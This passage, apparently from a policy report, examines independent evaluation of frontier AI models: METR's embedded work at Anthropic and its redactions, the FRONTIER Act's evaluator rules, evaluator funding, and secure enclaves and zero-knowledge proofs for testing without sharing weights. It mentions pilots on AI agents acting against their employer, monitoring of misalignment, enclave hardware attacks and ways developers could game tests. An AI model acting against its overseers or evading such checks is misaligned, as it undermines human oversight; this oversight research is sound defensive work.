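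- freedom to publish results
- unhampered access to the board and other governing bodies
- protection from retaliation
- several evaluators at each company, with different specialities and points of view

Protection from retaliation matters because a company can punish a critical evaluator by not inviting it back. Access to the board lets an evaluator raise a warning that the managers running a launch don't want to hear. Having several evaluators makes it harder for a company to rely on the most lenient one, though it also means more people know the company's secrets.

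The same month, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, though according to The Next Web, the company acknowledged in the same announcement that evaluation should not work this way.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cited two people familiar with the contract talks, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would expose trade secrets and that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They were discussing whether their own employees should watch the evaluators at work and whether to ban evaluators from being embedded at two companies at once. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies guard most closely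 can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes the companies' replies. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators say when it has made large cuts. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications, but it reserves the power to approve reports from firms new to its models until they have more experience. The sources said both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though one source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

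Anthropic's explanation for treating newcomers differently is plausible, because an inexperienced evaluator can misread a test or reveal something sensitive by accident. But the right to sign off on a report lets the company do much more than correct mistakes, and it applies to the firms least able to argue, since they have no record of published criticism and want to be hired again. A better rule for newcomers would let the company attach its objections to the report but not block its publication.

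Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report, describes a team of six with company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

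### What Anthropic kept out of METR's reports

METR had already been working inside Anthropic since August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for just over eleven weeks. That comes to roughly 140 working days, compared with 18 at OpenAI. METR conducted about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

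METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table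 of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the cuts were difficult to describe without revealing the confidential information.

Readers can use the table to judge how far to discount the published argument. They still can't check whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The private and public versions of Anthropic's own August risk report also differed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the company's figures that one leading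 indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but it did not tell readers how close the company was to the threshold, and only somebody with both versions could have pointed this out.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. In October, METR had reviewed the part of the same report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Examples withheld from the public led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

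Anthropic has nonetheless let METR publish unwelcome conclusions. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR has not always objected to the redactions, either. In October 2025, METR (2025) found the cuts to an earlier report justified on balance and accurately marked.

How much a company redacts probably depends on the subject. The four-company pilot covered AI agents that might act against their employer, and METR reported no important redactions beyond those it had noted. The November assessment covered how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and why, which is what a competitor wants to know. Evidence about weapons knowledge or weak safeguards would fall in between. Much of it would be of little use for building a better model, although some is too dangerous to publish.

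Anthropic's reason for the November cuts is also somewhat persuasive on safety grounds. If rivals could use the evidence to speed up their research, publishing it would worsen the problem METR was investigating.

Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* against relying on evaluators' verdicts. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. Readers of a company's accounts can accept a short opinion from its financial auditor because accountants largely agree on how to measure profit. AI evaluators have no such agreement, so other experts need to see the evidence to challenge a judgement and eventually to develop standards.

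Cotra's argument is persuasive for scientific questions, but it doesn't require every reader to see every secret. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reading of the evidence without the company's competitors seeing that evidence. This also supports the open letter's request for several evaluators at each company.

In its October and November reviews, METR broadly agreed with Anthropic that the current risk was low. Nobody has yet seen whether such terms would hold if an embedded evaluator concluded, a week before launch, that a model was too dangerous to release.

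### What the FRONTIER Act would settle

The FRONTIER Act, pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, would turn some of these negotiated terms into legal duties. A very large developer would have to give its IVO timely access to the unredacted records, systems and staff that the IVO reasonably needed. The developer could impose security and confidentiality rules only if they were "narrowly tailored" to protecting secrets, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. A developer that limited its IVO to seven agreed questions and denied it access to the main model would find that very hard to justify under the bill.

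The third party that audits a large developer each year would get weaker terms. It too could read unredacted material, but the developer could restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on the premises. The bill does not require those restrictions to be narrowly tailored.

The bill does less to settle who controls publication. Suppose an IVO finishes a critical report on 1 March. The Under Secretary and the developer receive it in full that day. By 15 March, the developer must tell the IVO what it will do about the problems, and the IVO then has a week to judge whether that is enough. By 31 March, the developer must send the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The timetable does not prevent the developer from launching a new model on 2 March.

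The developer therefore writes the public summary, and the section on IVOs gives them no right to publish their own. An IVO that thought the summary misleading could complain to the department but might be unable to tell the public. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence letting IVOs publish their main conclusions and a list of what the developer redacted. Even without that change, the government would be much better informed than it is now. If a licensed IVO had carried out METR's November assessment, officials could have read all the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public.

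The bill overrides confidentiality for the gravest findings. If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The developer cannot delay or edit the referral. METR's agreements with companies may allow something similar, but a legal duty protects the evaluator from being accused of breaking its contract.

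The 72 hours begin when the IVO makes its determination, not when it first finds troubling evidence, so an IVO reluctant to make one could keep investigating and put off the deadline indefinitely. An IVO may also hesitate over the word "imminent" when a dangerous model is still two months from release. A second deadline covers part of this gap. If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, the IVO must send a supplemental report to the department and the developer within seven days.

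A licence applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest, and IVOs would have to report their funding sources and audit the ties of their own staff and leaders. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report problems, but it could also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would bury the serious ones.

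The bill protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would accept work that could expose them to billions of dollars in claims. But a merely careless IVO would have little to fear from the courts, so the main deterrent to carelessness would have to be the threat to its licence.

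### Who should choose and pay the evaluator

Under the bill, the developer picks its IVO from the licensed organisations. The bill bars developers and their annual auditors from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars developers from making an auditor's payment depend on the result. It sets no such rules for IVOs, leaving their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. Even a flat fee leaves an evaluator with an incentive to please the developer, which can hire somebody else next time.

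Suppose two equally skilled licensed IVOs assess the same companies. One finds a serious deficiency in three of every ten assessments, and the other in one of every ten. Each developer has a reason to hire the lenient IVO, so its business grows while the strict one closes or relaxes its standards. If the department assigned assessments by lot, each would get half the work regardless of how many problems it found. Assignment would not make the lenient IVO stricter, but it would stop rewarding leniency. The Under Secretary could also use a power already in the bill to order a new assessment that checks an earlier one's findings.

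Brundage and colleagues support standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One option is a levy on developers. The FRONTIER Act already lets the department charge large developers for the cost of its register, so Congress could add a charge to fund the IVOs. Developers would still pay, but they would no longer decide who received the money.

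Philanthropy is the main alternative in use. METR accepts no funding from frontier developers, and its *Updates* page lists about $71 million in commitments raised over six months. Developers still give METR free access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Donations can support a few expert organisations, but a permanent legal duty needs funding that doesn't depend on donors' continued interest.

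Even evaluators that take no money from AI companies face doubts about their independence. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. Critics also object that some evaluators, including individuals at METR, have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

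AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. A rule that excluded anyone with a former colleague at a developer would probably exclude most of the competent candidates. Disclosure, cooling-off periods and a ban on shareholdings would do less damage. If an evaluator's spouse sits on a company's board, the conflict seems clear enough that the evaluator should step aside from work on that company.

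Some proposed replacements have worse problems. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would hand their secrets directly to competitors. Large contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients and are less closely tied to the AI research community. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations focus on performance and omit critical matters such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

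Developers have a fair claim to some say in the choice of evaluator, since they have to give it access to their most sensitive systems and will suffer if it is careless. The law could let a developer object to an assigned evaluator, or to a named member of its team, for a stated reason such as poor security or a recent job at a rival, but not for past criticism of the company. An official would decide within a few days, and a rejected objection would not delay the evaluator's access.

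## Testing a model without handing it over

Contracts, cooling-off periods and guarded offices reduce the risk that an evaluator will leak a developer's secrets, but the evaluator still knows them. Two techniques could let an outsider test a model without holding the weights. With a secure enclave, the test runs inside a sealed part of a processor that neither the developer nor the evaluator can look into. With a cryptographic proof, the developer runs the test on its own machines and shows mathematically that it reported the true result.

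### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe each side as having a private set of everything it wants to keep from the other and a required set of everything it needs to learn from the other. If one side's private set overlaps with the other's required set, they have a privacy problem. If this happens in both directions, the problem is mutual.

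In a safety test, both sides usually have information to protect. The evaluator would like to use the model's internals and training data, which the developer guards. The developer wants to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and handling the model securely, but watching closely enough to be sure would also reveal the evaluator's test questions.

Evaluators have good reason to guard those questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of them. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose software detected the official emissions test from cues such as steering wheel position and changed how the cars' emission controls worked. Volkswagen could do this because it knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer wouldn't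 need such software, because it controls the system and usually knows when a test is taking place.

The evaluator usually sends its questions to the developer's servers, and the developer promises not to keep them. The evaluator can't check that promise, so the makers of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

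Developers sometimes argue that they should see the tests because they could improve them. After METR, then called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's early models, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can instead tell the evaluator more about the model. The evaluator may waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but it keeps its independence. The lost time seems acceptable under a mandatory rule, because some developers will hope that the test finds nothing.

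### How an enclave keeps a secret

An enclave's security starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to produce a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When an enclave starts, the chip creates a second key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops. A technician at the cloud company who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

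Encryption does little to protect the weights if the enclave is running a program that sends them to a rival, so users also need to know what software is inside. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware to the operating system to the application, the layer before it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. This step is called measurement. The chip then signs the list of fingerprints to produce an attestation. Before sending any data, users compare the fingerprints in the attestation with those of software they trust. They also supply a random number that the attestation must include, so that nobody can reuse an old one from when the machine was running different software.

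A matching fingerprint identifies the software that is running, but somebody still has to find out what that software does. If the source code is public and always compiles into the same program, anyone can read it, rebuild it and compare fingerprints. One honest person can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch. The lowest layer is an exception because the chip makers keep their firmware secret. Users have to trust Intel or AMD for that layer, as they already do for the certificates.

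Measuring an enclave protects only the parts that are measured. WhatsApp uses enclaves to process some AI requests privately. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). In one case, the system loaded some of its settings after taking the fingerprints, so an insider could have misused those settings without changing the attestation.

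Bicakci (2026) stresses in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* that an attestation can show that the approved software processed the right input and that nobody changed the output, but not that the output is correct. A badly designed safety test will give a misleading score even when it runs in an enclave with a flawless attestation.

### Loading two secrets into one machine

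Cloud customers normally use an enclave to hide their data from the company that owns the computer. A safety test has two users who also want to hide things from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the solution with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes everything. Each millionaire sends in a balance only after checking that the enclave is running that program.

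For a model test, the procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its questions and the code that puts them to the model.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
4. If necessary, each side uploads a fake model or fake questions in the same format as the real ones, so that the other can write code that will work with them.
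5. Each side uploads its real secret and its code over an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reads and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the approved code and sends the result to whoever the two sides agreed should have it.

The sixth step is awkward because the code may also contain trade secrets. The millionaires can both read their whole program, but a developer may not want an evaluator to see how its model is put together. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list would include adding and multiplying arrays of numbers but exclude anything that can send data over a network. Because a model is largely an arrangement of such basic operations, the developer can keep that arrangement hidden while the evaluator confirms that the hidden code cannot send the evaluator's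 questions elsewhere.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt et al.) describes an early trial of this procedure from 2024. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this purpose called PySyft, ran the trial with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own models and tested it on only five rows from a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the model took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The evaluator could see the model's full architecture, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would for an unreleased model.

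Neither side had a real secret at stake in 2024, but that changed with a pilot Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model, and the *Double Blind Evals* paper gives the technical details. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that Google already offered to customers, in an enclave on Google Cloud. The machine had an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 graphics chip.

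AVERI's questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They were reserve questions that no model had ever processed, and they covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the replies.

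The paper does not report how the model scored, because the pilot was meant to test the arrangement. All of its authors work for participating organisations, but two outside bodies were willing to risk unused test questions, which lose much of their value if they leak. Google was also willing to load a commercial model.

AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the replies, so the enclave released more than a score. Human grading makes sense when grading requires judgement, but a developer that sees neither the questions nor the answers can't check whether the grading was fair. A developer that failed a mandatory test would reasonably want somebody to check. The two sides could agree on grading software and run it inside the enclave, or a second evaluator with the right clearance could regrade the replies.

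The pilot's guarantees were weaker than those of the full procedure. Rewriting Google's software so that Gemini ran only on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so part of the code that handled AVERI's questions remained proprietary. Nobody outside Google could inspect that code or check it against the approved list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild the system exactly because each build uses private signing keys.

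These weaknesses matter more because Google owned both the model and the cloud. Enclaves protect users from a cloud company that has no good reason to conspire with the chip maker or with one of the users. AVERI was using one to keep its questions from Google, which ran the computer. Running the same test on another company's cloud, with another party verifying the attestation, would have given AVERI much stronger protection without new technology.

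The model was also small. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at one byte per weight it can hold at most 80 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 13 chips, and more in practice, because the chips also need memory for the conversation. The connections between chips need encryption too, and the timing of messages between them could reveal something about the model, according to the paper on the 2024 trial. Size looks like an engineering problem that companies have commercial reasons to solve. Google Cloud (2026), for example, announced that it had worked with Apple, Intel and Nvidia to run an expanded version of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, an AI service that relies on this kind of protection.

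Enclaves slow a graphics chip by less than 5%, so computing speed is not much of an obstacle. Trask and colleagues found that the bottleneck was drawing up legal agreements and reviewing code. A regulator could spread this work over many tests. Once both sides have approved the software, a developer could load its next model into the same set-up, and only new or changed code would need another review. Without such preparation, the legal work could easily use up the 21 days that Senator Warner's bill allows before a launch.

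### What physical attacks put at risk

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published attacks on enclave hardware. These attacks weaken the guarantees that nobody can read an enclave's memory and that an attestation comes from a genuine enclave. The threat comes mainly from people with physical access to the machine. If an attacker extracts a chip's signing secrets, a fake enclave can produce a valid signature, and a remote user can't tell that the enclave is fake.

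noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the vendor's declared threat model for the H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks. That risk may be acceptable to a company renting computers from a large cloud provider, but in a government test of a frontier model, the people with access to the building could include the opponent that the enclave is supposed to keep out.

Suppose the NSA tests a model with classified questions under Warner's bill, but uses an enclave so that it never sees the weights. If the machine is in an NSA building, the developer has to trust one of the world's most capable intelligence agencies not to attack it. If the machine is in the developer's data centre, the NSA has to trust the developer not to attack it to get the questions.

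A neutral host would help both sides. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know, though they concede that developers may resist giving up control to one. An intermediary that only guarded an enclave would need less trust, because it could not see the evaluation without attacking its own machine. It could keep the machine in a locked room with cameras and let both sides inspect it before and after the test.

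### What a proof can show

Cryptographic proofs avoid the hardware problem because they don't depend on a secret in a chip staying hidden from the chip's owner. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) defines the two tools they use.

To make a commitment, the developer runs its model's weights and a random number through a mathematical function and publishes the short string that comes out. Nobody can learn anything about the weights from the string (cryptographers call this "hiding"), and the developer can't later claim that the string came from different weights (this is called "binding").

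A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An honest prover can always do this, but one without secret data that make the statement true has only a minuscule chance of convincing the verifier.

A toy example shows how this is possible. Suppose a model consists of two secret numbers, a = 4 and b = 7, and its score on an agreed test is 5a + 3b, which is 41. The developer wants to prove the score without revealing a or b. Both sides do their arithmetic on a clock with 101 hours, numbered from 0 to 100, so that 101 counts as 0 and 102 as 1. The developer publishes a commitment to each secret number, using a type of commitment that anyone can add together: from the commitments to two numbers, they can make a commitment to the sum without learning either number. The proof then goes as follows:

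1. The developer picks two random numbers as masks, say 60 and 88, and publishes commitments to them. It also announces the score that the masks would get, 5 × 60 + 3 × 88 = 564, which is 59 on the clock.
2. The evaluator tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the developer opens the two masks, and the evaluator checks that they score 59.
4. On tails, the developer opens only the sums, 4 + 60 = 64 and 7 + 88 = 95. The evaluator checks them against the combined commitments and works out their score, 5 × 64 + 3 × 95 = 605, which is 100 on the clock. This should equal the masks' score plus the model's score, and 59 + 41 is indeed 100.

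A developer whose model really scored 50 could not pass on both heads and tails. If it announced the masks' true score of 59, it would be caught on tails, because the sums would score 59 + 50 instead of 59 + 41. If it announced a false score for the masks in order to pass on tails, it would be caught on heads. Each round therefore has at least a one-in-two chance of catching a false claim. After 20 rounds with fresh masks, the chance that a false claim goes undetected is at most 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

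The evaluator learns only the score. On heads, it sees two random numbers that have nothing to do with the model. On tails, it sees the secret numbers after the developer has moved each one a random distance round the clock, so every result from 0 to 100 was equally likely. The evaluator never sees a mask and its sum together, so it can't subtract one from the other to recover a secret number.

Real systems replace the coin tosses with a hash of the developer's own messages, so anyone can check the finished proof later without talking to the developer. In the toy version, a model that scored 142 could also pass as one that scored 41, because both numbers fall on the same hour of the clock. A real system must therefore prove that no number has gone all the way round. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) works through this problem for every step of a language model's arithmetic.

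A good score on questions that the developer already knew says little about fresh ones, so the developer should commit to its model before anyone draws the questions. (The same commitment can help show that the model on sale is the one that took the test.)

### How large a model anyone can prove

In 2024 this kind of audit worked only for much smaller systems. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system for auditing small image classifiers and film recommenders. A developer committed to its training data and weights, proved that it had trained the model on those data, and then proved that its answers to an auditor's questions were correct. Checking 1,020 training images of flowers for copies of other people's work cost $108. Finding out how a recommender would have behaved with different training inputs cost $8,456,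 because the developer had to prove the training twice. ZkAudit hid the weights but revealed the architecture, and it did not protect against earlier tampering with the training data.

Since then the models have become much larger. Solberg's system, also called Sable, takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip to prove that Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, produced a given sequence of 4,096 tokens. The proof costs 6.4 cents. An older system, zkLLM, needed 388.3 seconds for Llama-2-7B, which is less than a quarter of the size, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Proving times still vary enormously with the hardware and the method. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured about 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large with only 16 tokens, using a different system on an ordinary processor.

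The largest model in this literature is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for any one token. Anthropic's FlashProve proves Maverick's output at about 111 tokens a second on one H100, so 1,024 tokens take around nine seconds. Unlike Sable, FlashProve also hides the weights. Solberg warns that Sable would reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so in its present form Sable suits open models.

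A regulator could easily afford to prove a test of 1,000 questions with 4,096 tokens each, which at Sable's prices would cost $64 and keep one chip busy for about 26 hours. Long tests of bigger models would be much more expensive to prove. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve at 71 to 93 times the time that a fast commercial set-up needs to read the same text. If a test uses $10,000 of computing, a proof at 41 to 50 times that cost would add $410,000 to $500,000. If the test runs for a day, proving it within 21 days would require at least two or three times as many chips as the test itself.

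By default, each FlashProve proof also covers only one token, the model's most likely next token after a 1,024-token passage. That is enough for a multiple-choice exam with one-letter answers. FlashProve can check every token of a long reply, but against a looser standard.

The proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one that customers use. Commercial systems round decimals in ways that can vary with the hardware and the number of requests being handled at once. A proof needs arithmetic that gives the same result every time, so both Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the ordinary model at 86.3% of positions. On two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the ordinary ones on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 on GSM8K,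 a set of school mathematics problems. If the danger threshold is 60%, a gap of that size hardly matters for a model that scores 20%, but it could change the verdict for one that scores 59%, and the evaluator would then need to test the real model as well.

Song tries to prove what the commercial system computes by checking a random sample of the work. Sampling reduces the work of proving but weakens the guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in each category, on every reply, and still pass. Stricter settings require more computation, and Song's method has so far produced full proofs only for much smaller models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes another shortcut that takes milliseconds, but its proofs include the weights along the path it checks, so a developer with a secret model would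 have to reveal some of them each time.

Similar methods can prove facts about training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters take between 15.7 and 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge. Frontier models are trained on trillions of tokens, so a regulator could check a few samples this way but not the whole run.

### Which technique suits which test

To produce a proof, the developer has to run the model on the evaluator's questions, so it sees them. Faster chips won't remove this disadvantage, and Bucknall and colleagues criticise earlier proposals for zero-knowledge audits on these grounds. If the developer has already committed to its model, it can't use the questions to cheat on that test, but the evaluator can't safely reuse them on the next model. Classified questions couldn't be shown to the developer even once.

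Other kinds of cryptography could in principle hide both the questions and the weights without special hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data it can't read, and multi-party computation splits a calculation so that no participant sees all of it. Bicakci considers both impractical for language models and homomorphic encryption too slow by several orders of magnitude. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that training even a small eight-layer image network with a cheat-proof form of multi-party computation might require participants to exchange 5 petabytes of data.

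| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the weights from the evaluator | Yes | Yes |
| Hides the questions from the developer | Yes, if the evaluator can vet all the code | No |
| What users must trust | The chip maker, the people near the machine and the approved software | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof |
| Extra computing | Less than 5% | Roughly 40 to 90 times the original computation |
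| Largest model tested or proved | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on one H100 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters |
| Most useful for | Secret question sets | Short tests whose results must convince outsiders |

The enclave is clearly the better choice today for a regulator that wants to put secret questions to an unreleased model. It takes few resources, and of the two options, only it protects both the developer and the regulator. It could also make some riskier access safer. For example, a developer could load a helpful-only version, and the evaluator could measure its abilities without having a copy that somebody might steal. Evaluators could probably fine-tune a model inside an enclave too, although both trials only involved asking a model questions.

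Proofs are more useful than enclaves when people don't trust the hardware or whoever is guarding it. Anyone can check a published proof years later, but relying on an old enclave test means trusting that the chip was secure at the time. Rival governments verifying claims about each other's models might accept a proof when neither would accept a chip from the other's suppliers. Proofs still depend on correct software. Solberg notes that FlashProve's designers used a computer to check the mathematics of its protocol, but only tested the programs that carry it out.

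Both techniques work best when the two sides can write down the whole test beforehand, but some of the most valuable testing is improvised. An expert probing a model for dangerous knowledge of biology reads a reply, notices something odd and asks an unplanned question. An enclave could host that conversation, but if the expert wanted to read the model's activations or attach a new tool, the developer would have to approve more code and might worry that the extra output revealed part of the secret. With a proof, the developer would see every question as the expert asked it and could work out what the expert suspected.

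Long cyberattack exercises are difficult to run in an enclave because the model needs tools and other computers to attack, while the enclave is safe only if its software restricts what can leave it. Evaluators could build the practice network inside the enclave, but both sides would then have to vet the network's software too. Proving every step of an exercise that runs for hours would take a lot of computation.

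A trial of whether the model helps novices do better in a laboratory depends mostly on what people do away from the computer. Company audits also go beyond the model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and read governance records, and an auditor can't use either technique to find out whether an engineer who raised a concern got an honest answer.

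## How false, incomplete or missing reports can be detected

Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs can show how one model answered one set of questions, but not whether the developer went on to sell that model, left a worse result out of its report, or has a stronger model that it never mentioned. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that California's SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

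### Matching the released model to the tested one

Developers often change a model between testing and launch, sometimes for good reasons. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one case. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, got access on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them. SecureBio received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

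The change made the model safer, and the versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A rule that froze a model on the first day of testing would have prevented the fix. But the October findings described a different system from the one customers got, and a regulator with only the final report would have to take OpenAI's word that nothing else changed in the last four days.

A hash of the model's weights would help a regulator check, with little effort, whether the released model is the one that was tested. At the time of the test, the evaluator computes the hash of the file that holds the weights and sends it to the regulator. After the launch, an inspector computes the hash of the file on the machines that serve customers. If the two hashes match, the weights are the same. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, so the developer can keep them secret. When a developer publishes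 its weights, anyone who downloads them can do the check.

If the hashes of the tested and released weights don't match, the inspector learns that the files differ but not whether the difference matters. Developers often round the weights to fewer digits before launch to make a model cheaper to run, and that alone changes the hash. The simplest remedy is to round the weights before testing.

A fingerprint match can also be misleading. The variants that SecureBio tested shared one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) but had different safeguards. The checkpoint's fingerprint would not show whether OpenAI had turned the filters on, so the regulator's record also needs to cover the filters, standing instructions and tools. The inspector also has to know that customers' requests go to the machine under inspection. If the developer ran its commercial service in enclaves, attestations from those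 machines could help confirm this.

Evaluators can also check from outside by sending the released product the same prompts they used before launch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tested version complied with 1% of dangerous requests, but the released product complies with 12 out of 200, when about two would be expected. An unchanged system would comply with 12 or more only about once in a million tries, so something has changed. The evaluator still can't tell whether the cause is a new set of weights or a weaker filter, and 200 requests are too few to reveal small changes. The evaluator also has to use accounts the developer doesn't recognise, or the developer may give them special treatment.

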